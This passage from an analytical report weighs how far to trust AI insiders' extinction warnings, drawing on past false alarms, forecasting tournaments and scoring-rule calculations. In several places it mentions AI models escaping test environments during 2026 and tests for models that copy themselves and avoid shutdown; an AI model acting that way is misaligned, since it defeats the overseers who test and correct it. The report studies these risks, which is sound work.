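Molina and Rowland's ozone warning came from a university laboratory as a research paper, which is the better kind of source. Hubinger is harder to place because he is a working scientist at a company that publishes a lot of research, but his 10% appeared in a reply on X and did not come from a study. Coxon's resignation post looks more like advocacy. Both men also spoke when Americans were already angry about data centers and alarmed by the summer's security incidents, which is a mildly bad sign according to Mazur's evidence. Coxon arranged newspaper coverage in advance, but that should not count for or against him.

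Rachel Carson is a famous exception to Mazur's rules. *Silent Spring* (1962) warned that the pesticide DDT was harming wildlife, and Carson was right about the wildlife. Both of Mazur's clues would have counted against her, because she had some scientific training but was not a research scientist at an institution, and because her readers remembered two recent alarms, a false one over weedkiller on cranberries and a true one over the drug thalidomide. As Anderson points out, the odds are a poor guide to a single case.

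### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked instead for regulation that had proved needless. They wrote for the European Environment Agency, whose editors had earlier asked industry for examples and received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts in universities, companies, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction, and accepted four as false alarms.

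Their definition of a false alarm has two conditions. First, a regulator must have suspected a risk and acted against it, for example with a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. A decision to do more research does not count. Second, later evidence must give at least "high confidence" (67% or more on the scale they use) that the activity did not pose the suspected risk.

Four cases met both conditions: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, a 1977 rule requiring labels to warn of cancer from the sweetener saccharin, the US Department of Agriculture's 1971 decision to plant extra corn against a blight that did not return, and the Food and Drug Administration's reluctance to allow food irradiation. Hansen and Tickner found little in common among these mistakes. They sorted the other 84 cases into five groups.

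| Group | Reason for rejecting the case | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risks | evidence indicates that the danger existed | acid rain, which damaged mountain forests of spruce and fir |
| "The jury is still out" | evidence of safety falls short of high confidence | long-term use of mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarms | no regulator acted | the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism |
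| Too narrow a definition of risk | critics considered one danger and ignored others | hair dyes and certain cancers |
| Risk–risk trade-offs | removing one danger would create another | nitrites in cured meat, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |

Whether the vaccine warning counts as a false alarm depends on the definition. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested a link between the vaccine and autism on the basis of 12 children, and large studies later found none. Hansen and Tickner do not count this as a false alarm, because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine throughout. That suits their purpose of finding out whether precaution leads to bad regulation. But a parent in 1998 wanted to know whether the vaccine was dangerous, and in that sense the alarm was false regardless of what regulators did. Many parents refused the vaccine without being told to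 by any regulator. The claim had also appeared in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, so Mazur's best clue would have misled them.

Different definitions give very different rates from the same 88 cases. Hansen and Tickner classify about a third of the cases as real risks and about a third as unsettled, which leaves about 26 in three smaller groups.

| Counting rule | False alarms | Cases counted | Share |
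|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Tickner's definition | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| The same, leaving out unsettled cases | 4 | about 59 | 7% |
| Adding the three smaller groups to the false alarms, still without unsettled cases | about 30 | about 59 | 51% |
| Counting everything except the real risks | about 59 | 88 | 67% |

The 51% is too high, since nitrites can form carcinogens, and the 5% is too low for anyone who wants to know whether to believe a warning. None of the four figures measures how often warnings fail, because the list came from people looking for failures. If critics of regulation offer 88 examples of needless alarm and about 29 turn out to be real dangers, the critics were careless, but we still don't know what share of all warnings are false alarms. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are far rarer than ignored dangers, but they would have needed a list of warnings in general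 to show that.

The count had already drawn an objection when it first appeared, in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, called the project an excellent idea but objected that the researchers had labeled many uncertain risks "real". They had sometimes treated a statistical association as a proven cause, or a regulator's deliberately cautious upper limit as the true value. They had also used assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that the feared harm from dioxin was real. Cox argued that researchers using criteria like these would find few false alarms even if there were many.

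Cox's objection would remove more cases from the group of real risks than it would add to the group of false alarms, because failing to prove a danger doesn't disprove it. If half of the 29 "real" risks were merely uncertain, the share of false alarms would still be 5% under Hansen and Tickner's own definition, but would rise from 67% to more than 80% under the loosest rule. The two sides disagree mainly about who should have to prove what. Safety is hard to prove, so a false alarm can remain "unsettled" for decades. The World Health Organization's cancer agency, for example, had placed only one substance in its category for things that probably do not cause cancer.

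### A checklist for recognizing sound warnings

Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, had warned about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001. In *Warnings* (2017), he and R. P. Eddy tried to describe how a listener could recognize a correct warning in time. They call a person whose correct warning goes unheeded a "Cassandra", after the prophet in Greek myth. In a talk that MIT News covered in *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke said that a Cassandra is a recognized expert in the relevant field, works from data, and gives the data to other experts and invites them to prove the warning wrong.

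The book's checklist, the "Cassandra Coefficient", covers the warning itself, the decision makers, the person giving the warning and the critics. In Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, Peter McCluskey, an investor, goes through 24 items. Some are plainly useful, such as whether the person is a proven technical expert and whether a response to the danger is available. Many others are reasons people ignore true warnings: nothing similar has happened before, the danger sounds outlandish, nobody is responsible for acting, or the person giving the warning is off-putting.

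Items of the second sort probably have a likelihood ratio close to 1, because people ignore false warnings for the same reasons. An outlandish danger may be real or imaginary, and cranks can be at least as off-putting as neglected experts. McCluskey makes a similar point about the book's chapter on an analyst who foresaw the near-collapse of the bank Citigroup in 2008. He writes that thousands of equally competent people warn about particular companies, and that he ignores most of them because the correct warnings look so much like the mistaken ones.

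McCluskey also tried the checklist on Bernard Madoff, whose investment business collapsed in December 2008 and proved to be an enormous fraud. Many finance experts had been suspicious for years. McCluskey found that ten items supported their warnings, eight did not, and six were unclear but probably did not. The people giving the warnings scored high, but the warnings and the critics scored low. He concluded that the checklist would have led him to give the warnings "somewhat low priority". He suspects that Clarke and Eddy would score some items differently. A checklist is of limited use if careful readers disagree about a case whose outcome they know. When he began applying it to other warnings, including those about al-Qaeda in the late 1990s, his answer each time was "maybe".

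Clarke and Eddy included AI among their current warnings and named Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, as the possible Cassandra. McCluskey thinks they described Yudkowsky's concerns fairly well but made two mistakes. The first was writing that nearly every expert in the field expected an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process of AI improving itself, within seventy years, and that most expected it by 2040. McCluskey says fewer than half did. The second was saying that Yudkowsky wanted checks and balances to keep advanced AI under control, an idea McCluskey compares to mice trying to control humans by setting up checks and balances among the humans.

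The exaggerated consensus is the more serious mistake, because agreement among other experts is one of the few things an outsider can check. Today's insiders would score well on the items about expertise and a sense of responsibility. They have data on how present models behave but none on a superintelligence, so other experts can't yet try to prove them wrong on the step that matters most, as Clarke invites them to.

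Clarke's own judgment also calls for some caution. At the same event he said the sea could rise 6 to 9 meters by 2050 or 2075, and he described the consensus estimate as 3 meters by 2100. Even 6 meters by 2075 would have required an average rise of about 10 cm a year from the time he spoke, compared with a recent rate of about 0.5 cm a year.

### The argument from failed prophecies

Most people who cite past warnings to argue against AI insiders list failures without counting how often warnings were right. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as things that were supposed to destroy civilization, and ends with AI. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, makes a more careful argument of this kind. In an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he accepts that climate change and nuclear war are real threats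 and that the ozone hole was a real problem. He also says that Y2K does not prove every warning false.

Pinker argues that people would produce frightening forecasts whether or not the danger was real. They overrate the probability of whatever they can easily picture. Commentators seem serious and responsible when they predict disaster, and naive when they reassure. Stories of technology ruining its makers go back at least to Prometheus. If he is right, the existence of an alarming forecast is weak evidence of danger, because we would expect to hear one in a safe world too. He adds that false alarms also do damage. Fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist drove the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped to justify the invasion of 2003.

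On 20 September 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate about AI. Alexander had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which one branch ends with AI exterminating humanity. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that debates reward showmanship and that bets should be about verifiable predictions. He stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous".

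Alexander's reply quotes Pinker's argument that an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. On this view, a machine could not simply think its way to unlimited power. This is a better argument than a list of failed prophecies because it concerns AI directly and would still hold if every earlier prophecy had come true.

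Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs only a modest premise, that each generation of models has been more capable than the last and nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He also cites Pinker's past forecasts. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would still fail at tasks such as adding one trophy to two, but GPT-4 overcame these failures. In 2023 he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially", but by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander is right that this record is poor, and Pinker's forecasts of AI capabilities deserve less weight because of it. But the record doesn't test Pinker's other claims, that an intelligent system need not want to dominate and that people would not hand over control to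 a system they had not tested.

Pinker (2026) returned to the subject at length in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, noting that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in the satirical commentary *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker as calling such odds "moods with decimal points". The criticism applies equally to Pinker's own "preposterous", which expresses a very low probability.

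### The coffee argument

Alexander had already addressed the argument from failed prophecies in his Astral Codex Ten essay *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). He was responding to a social media thread which argued that AI would prove harmless because people had once feared coffee and it proved harmless. He objects that a single false alarm shows only that false alarms sometimes happen, which everybody already knew.

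Alexander then looks for a better argument that the coffee thread might have been making. The story might be meant to remind us of many other needless panics, but people have also taken many dangers too lightly, including tobacco, leaded gasoline and the painkiller OxyContin. The critic would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander thinks that nobody has done so and that it may be impossible. Coffee might instead be meant as a sample from all past worries. A case drawn at random would carry a little weight, but one picked because it was a false alarm carries almost none, since anyone who looks for a false alarm will always find one.

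Alexander applies the same test to his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Alexander admits that this, too, is a single chosen case and shows very little about whether superintelligence is possible. He adds in a footnote that the coffee story is not even a false alarm. Rulers feared that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and meetings there did contribute to the revolutions in England and France.

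Mazur had attempted the kind of count Alexander was asking for, though only for American health alarms, and neither kind of mistake was clearly more common. Alexander's essay fully answers the coffee thread but only partly answers Pinker, who gives reasons to expect too many alarms. Alexander replies that people also have a motive to ignore problems that would be frightening to think about or expensive to fix. Both tendencies surely exist, and neither man has measured which is stronger. An earlier response to Pinker, *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018), concluded only that many mistaken predictions are no reason to dismiss every such worry.

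### Why nobody records a correct forecast of extinction

Every past forecast of human extinction has failed, but nobody could ever find a different record, because a correct forecast would have left no one to count it. This is a problem for the narrower version of the historical argument, which infers from that record that the next extinction forecast will probably fail too.

Suppose that people on many planets each make 20 unrelated forecasts of their own extinction, and that every forecast has a 10% chance of being right. On about 12% of the planets, all 20 forecasts fail, and the survivors look back on 20 failures out of 20. If each forecast had only a 0.01% chance of being right, nearly all the planets would survive, and their inhabitants would look back on the same record. On this reasoning, survivors cannot tell from a perfect run of failures whether each forecast had a 10% or a 0.01%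 chance of being right.

Not everyone accepts this. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but should still suspect that they meant to miss. People who have survived 20 forecast catastrophes might likewise reason that their survival was about eight times as likely if the forecasts were nearly worthless (99.8%) as if each catastrophe had a 10% chance (12%). Philosophers disagree about whether one's own survival counts as evidence. Even if it does, surviving a single catastrophe forecast at 10% is only weak evidence against the forecast, and the same would be true of a safe decade for AI.

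The problem mostly doesn't apply to lesser disasters, because they leave plenty of witnesses. If two histories were equally likely, one with a disaster that killed 10% of people and one without, a person picked at random from all the survivors of both would come from the disaster history 47% of the time, compared with 50% if nobody had died. For a disaster that kills half of humanity, the figure is 33%, and for extinction it is zero. Survivorship therefore barely distorts the record of warnings about famine, war and disease. Alexander lists the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as cases in which prophecies of mass death came true.

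People can also check forecasts of smaller harms from AI. If weaker systems would probably cause visible accidents before any system could kill everyone, then years without such accidents should lower a listener's estimate of catastrophe. They should lower it less if Hubinger is right that the main danger lies in rapid self-improvement, because there might then be little time between the first serious accident and one that kills everyone.

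People can occasionally test a forecast of extinction by looking somewhere uninhabited. Pinker mentions the fear that a particle collider could create a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that would convert everything around it. Physicists who assessed this risk around 2000 pointed to the Moon, which cosmic rays have bombarded for billions of years without destroying it. The Moon's survival is sound evidence because humans could still have been alive to see it ruined. Nobody has found a comparable test for forecasts of extinction from AI.

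### Comparing the cases by their features

Even without a usable accuracy rate for extinction forecasts, a listener can ask whether the AI warnings look more like past warnings that came true or those that failed. Five features are worth comparing: a mechanism others can check, replication by outsiders, early signs anyone can measure, a stated date, and a willingness to revise.

The AI insiders do best on the parts of the mechanism that involve existing systems. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, makes a similar distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He considers Coxon well placed to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but says other parts of Coxon's warning are speculative or outside his expertise. Nobody can test a superintelligence, but outside researchers can test released models, and unreleased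 ones with permission.

Early signs exist, such as the summer's escapes from test environments, but experts disagree about what they mean. The ozone theory was much easier to test, because the balloon measurements of 1975 could have refuted it. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction doesn't imply any particular number of escapes by 2026, so counting escapes cannot refute it.

Some of the insiders' forecasts now have dates, though these are easily misreported. Hubinger said "within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes him correctly but then gives the deadline as 2030, about six years too early. In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris made a forecast for a much shorter period, quoted in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026). He put the chance that within a year misaligned AI will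 prevent people from living normally at "maybe 20%", counting death, enslavement, and related wars or biological weapons. In most versions of that outcome, someone would survive to check the forecast. If Shlegeris repeated it every year and nothing happened, it would take 14 years for the evidence to favor someone who had said the chance was close to zero by 20 to 1.

Insiders revise their forecasts. Wennerberg reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, updated its dates in November and now expects an AI that can match a laboratory's researchers in 2027. A revision is a good sign only if the evidence could also have moved the forecast the other way. Official estimates of ozone loss went up, down and up again as chemists remeasured the chemical reactions involved. Hendrycks's p(doom), by contrast, rose from about 20% to more than 80%, though one person's revision doesn't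 show that insiders revise only towards alarm.

Four past cases can't establish which features matter. Two of the warnings came true and two failed. If a coin toss decided whether each case had a given feature, that feature would perfectly separate the true warnings from the failed ones one time in eight. With five such features, at least one would do so about half the time. A stated date, for example, is more common among the failures in the table, but mainly because a date lets everyone see that a forecast has failed. Outside tests of the mechanism deserve the most attention because they can change a listener's estimate before the outcome is known, regardless of who gave the warning.

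| Warning | Checkable mechanism | Outside replication | Measurable early signs | Stated date | Willingness to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Yes: chlorine chemistry and a predicted curve for CFC-11 | Yes: two balloon groups in 1975 | Yes: CFC levels early on, but ozone loss only in 1985 | No: an eventual loss over many decades | Yes, in both directions |
| Pandemics | Yes for how viruses spread, no for which one and when | Yes: laboratories in many countries | Yes, but unreliable: the Fort Dix virus did not spread | Rarely; the date given in 1976 was wrong | Mixed: officials kept the 1976 plan after cases stopped |
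| Famine | Partly: population growth, but not food supply | Little: others shared the fear without testing it | Yes: harvests and death rates, which moved the other way | Yes: the 1970s | Little: later editions added the 1980s |
| Nuclear war | Partly: accidents and false alarms occur, at an unknown rate | No: nobody can rerun a crisis | Near misses, which experts interpret in opposite ways | Sometimes: Snow gave ten years | Mixed: Kahn became an optimist, Morgenthau did not change his mind |
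| AI insiders' warnings | Partly: behavior of present models, but not the steps to extinction | Partly: released models only | Growing ability and escapes from tests, of disputed meaning | Sometimes: ten years for Hubinger, one for Shlegeris, often none | Yes, but the clearest example moved towards alarm |

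## Forecasting tournaments and the limits of scoring rare disasters

Past warnings give no usable success rate for forecasts of extinction. A listener could instead ask people who have forecast other things well about AI. Tetlock's earlier forecasting contests identified *superforecasters*, generalists who did unusually well at predicting elections, wars and economic figures, mostly over months rather than decades. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, brought superforecasters and specialists together, asked both groups about the main threats to humanity, and offered them money to change each other's minds.

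### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialized in AI. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts and forecast again. The organizers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups argued and revised their answers. In a fourth stage, everyone could revise one last time.

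The organizers paid for accurate forecasts and for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They could score forecasts for the years up to 2030 against what actually happened. For later years, they used reciprocal scoring, which scores participants on how well they predict one another's forecasts.

A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The table shows the median forecasts for AI, which Rose Hadshar compiled with the institute's staff.

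| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts gave extinction by 2100 about eight times the probability that the superforecasters did, and extinction by 2030 two hundred times the probability. Even the experts' estimates were far below those of today's insiders. Hubinger's minimum of 10% for a single decade is more than three times the median AI expert's estimate for the rest of the century. Timing may explain some of that difference, since the tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

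The medians also hide wide disagreement within each group. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that three-quarters of the superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% or less, while the middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Quoting only the experts' median of 3% leaves out that nearly fiftyfold range.

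Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They would find this puzzling if participants were patiently weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of being embarrassed by events. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

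The most worried participants' reluctance to change their estimates counts against them, but the superforecasters were just as stubborn. A more charitable explanation for both groups is that people who have exchanged all their arguments have little left to learn from each other's numbers. They still differ in where they started and in how they judge the same arguments, and more discussion does little to change that.

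The two groups disagreed less about what to do. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%). The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only in the survey after the tournament, when they had to divide $50 billion from scratch. An estimate of 0.38% is evidently high enough to justify some more research, as the cost thresholds discussed earlier suggest.

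### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Those 38 were about AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the scores.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the 3rd percentile.

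On AI, both groups expected much less progress than occurred. The table shows the probability each gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
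| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each row favors the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that treats the outcomes as independent, when they largely result from language models improving faster than almost anyone expected. The combined evidence is therefore closer in strength to a single row.

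The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts also expected faster change than the superforecasters in AI, where they were more accurate. Their better scores on AI may therefore owe less to inside knowledge than to a general tendency of specialists to expect a lot from their own field, which happened to be justified for AI.

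Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the existing trend. Combining forecasts helped considerably, but even the group medians did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Predicting little change scores well on such questions, so the result is little evidence of how the rules would perform when something drastic happens. A rule that always predicts no change would also put the chance of human extinction at zero every year, and would score perfectly in every year before extinction occurred.

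The organizers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range risk estimates to trust. They divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill only roughly, which makes any real correlation look smaller than it is. Still, the data give no reason to trust either the more worried or the less worried participants over the other group.

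### Preferring superforecasters

Before these results, people commonly settled the disagreement in the superforecasters' favor. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust both sets of estimates, but they wrote that anyone who gives the estimates any credence should prefer those of the forecasting experts, because earlier research had found that specialists predict less well than trained forecasters. That research mostly covered geopolitics. On the questions closest to the one at issue, the superforecasters had no advantage overall and were clearly behind on AI.

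Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored several groups' predictions against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, during the year. By October an OpenAI model had solved one of them, Navier–Stokes.

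Adopting the experts' 3% instead would be a mistake, because speed of progress is only one component of an extinction forecast. Most of the superforecasters gave a rough indication of how much it matters in a survey after the tournament. The survey asked them to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labor, or had transformed the world to a similar degree. On that assumption, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, compared with the same people's median tournament forecast of 0.225% for AI extinction. The AI experts who answered put it at 6%, compared with 2% in the tournament.

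The superforecasters' expectation of slow progress explains some of their low estimate, but most of the gap between the two groups remains when both assume the technology arrives. A superforecaster who now accepts that progress will be fast has reason to move from about 0.2% to 1%. The figure should be higher still if the technology arrives well before 2070, because more of the danger would then fall within this century. The superforecasters gave 3% for extinction by 2200, which suggests roughly where the revised figure might end up.

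The 2025 scores remove a reason for giving one group much more weight than the other. Weighting them equally under the log-odds rule puts the probability of extinction by 2100 at about 1.1%. Any errors the groups share would also affect that figure, and both groups' failure to foresee the Olympiad result shows that such errors can be large.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

The tournament did not explain why months of argument had achieved so little. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again on a smaller scale. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were seriously concerned. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned experts. Catastrophe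 here meant extinction, or a collapse from which humanity would not recover, by 2100.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, held video calls and learned to summarize each other's arguments well. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small convergence did not come from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

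The main task was to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer should narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

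That figure is an average over the possible answers, and a particular answer could change someone's estimate a lot. To show how informative the better questions were, Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and sees a one-in-five chance of some reassuring event by 2030. The estimate drops to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes still average 25%, because someone who expected the evidence to lower their estimate should have lowered it already. For the same reason, two people who still disagree widely after long discussion will rarely find a single question that both expect to bring their estimates closer together.

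The skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them, though multi-step theoretical arguments had not. The escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026 are evidence of roughly that kind, whether or not they meet the wording of the METR question. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research. Neither side expected to learn much from AI's economic effects or its scores on most capability tests. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would have changed their minds by 2030. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would treat a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence.

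The groups agreed on some large questions. The skeptics saw a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics put 30% and the concerned group 40% on at least one severe outcome, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human wellbeing. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450.

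Most of the dispute was about how quickly powerful AI would turn into AI that could overpower humanity, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived on their continent. Eight weeks of discussion gave neither group a reason to abandon its reference class, and an insider's technical knowledge would not show which one is right.

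The groups' attitudes were also closer than the gap between their probabilities suggests. Several skeptics considered their own estimates alarmingly high, and one wrote that the policy response should be the same for a 1% chance of most of humanity dying as for a 25% chance.

### How many forecasts would expose an alarmist

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long forecasting record can't show which group is right, because scoring rules barely penalize people who exaggerate small probabilities. There is good reason to suspect that forecasters do this. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* summarizes several studies in which people overestimated the chance of rare events and avoided stating probabilities close to 0 or 1, a habit that can persist even when researchers average many people's answers.

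Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. F is clearly the better forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each must make before F has a 95% chance of getting the better score.

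They calculate that it would take on the order of 100 million with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and about a trillion with the Brier score. The numbers are so large because G is wrong on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly, while luck on all the other events moves both forecasters' totals. That luck differs between the forecasters because they forecast different events.

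That last condition matters most, and a tournament doesn't meet it because its participants all answer the same questions. F and G would then give identical answers to 99 of every 100 questions and receive identical scores on them whatever the outcomes, so luck on those questions wouldn't affect the gap between their scores. The calculation that follows is this report's own.

Call the floor e, so that e = 0.01 here, and take a question whose true probability p is below it. F's lead over G on the log score is

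ln(p ÷ e) if the event happens, and about e − p if it does not.

The first quantity is negative, because G gave the event a higher probability and gains when it occurs. F's average lead, with each quantity weighted by its probability, is about p × ln(p ÷ e) + e − p. Averaged over all values of p between 0 and e, this is e/4. Nearly all the variance comes from the few occasions when the event happens. It is about p × (ln(p ÷ e))², which also averages e/4 over the same range. The mean and the variance are therefore both about 0.0025 per question.

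After n such questions F's expected lead is n × e/4, and its standard deviation is the square root of the same number. F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which requires

n × e/4 = 1.645², or n ≈ 10.8 ÷ e ≈ 1,080.

About 1,000 questions are enough if all of them have true probabilities under 1%. In a general mixture, only one question in 100 is that unlikely, so F and G would have to answer about 100,000. About 800 rare questions are enough with the Brier score, since its mean gap on them is e²/3 and its variance is e³/3.

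| What F and G answer | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions of every probability (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| The same questions, of every probability | about 100,000 | about 80,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities under 1% | about 1,000 | about 800 |

The lower rows are approximate because only about five of the events in a thousand such questions would happen, so a single surprise could shift the result. The top row leaves out constant factors. Including them would raise the log-score figure to about 2 billion and widen the contrast. Organizers can pick out the useful questions without knowing the true probabilities by looking for the ones to which G gives exactly 1%.

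G would be easier to catch if the exaggeration were larger. If G gave 1% to events that are really one in a million, and 300 independent events of this kind all failed to happen, the result would favor F by about 20 to 1, since 0.99^300 is about one-twentieth. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call a systematic overestimate of rare events undetectable, although a typical set of forecasting questions would not reveal it, and the tournament's 172 were far too few.

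Narayanan and Kapoor add that the log score pushes forecasters upward, because a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it occurs. Even so, a reader commenting on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* noticed that the lowest superforecaster answer for extinction by 2030 was exactly 0, though rounding may explain it. The log score rewards uncertain forecasters for reporting the average of the probabilities they are considering, which is also the correct probability to act on, so the scoring rule doesn't distort their forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the score rewards the average, but they still argue that an uncertain forecaster will rationally choose the higher end of their range.

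Their other objection still holds. If a forecaster who had called elections accurately predicted that aliens would land within a year, the election record would not be a good reason to believe the prediction. Forecasts of a thousand unlikely bankruptcies, hurricanes and election upsets could show that someone estimates small probabilities well. But trusting that person's 0.4% for extinction also requires assuming that the skill carries over to an event unlike any of those. A long record can only rule out the suspicion that a forecaster inflates every small probability.

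### Scoring forecasters against one another

Ordinary scoring also takes too long. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that standard tournaments are poorly suited to producing useful forecasts of such risks, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Reciprocal scoring is an attempt to get around this. Organizers divide people with strong forecasting records into separate teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast, so they can score the predictions without waiting for the event.

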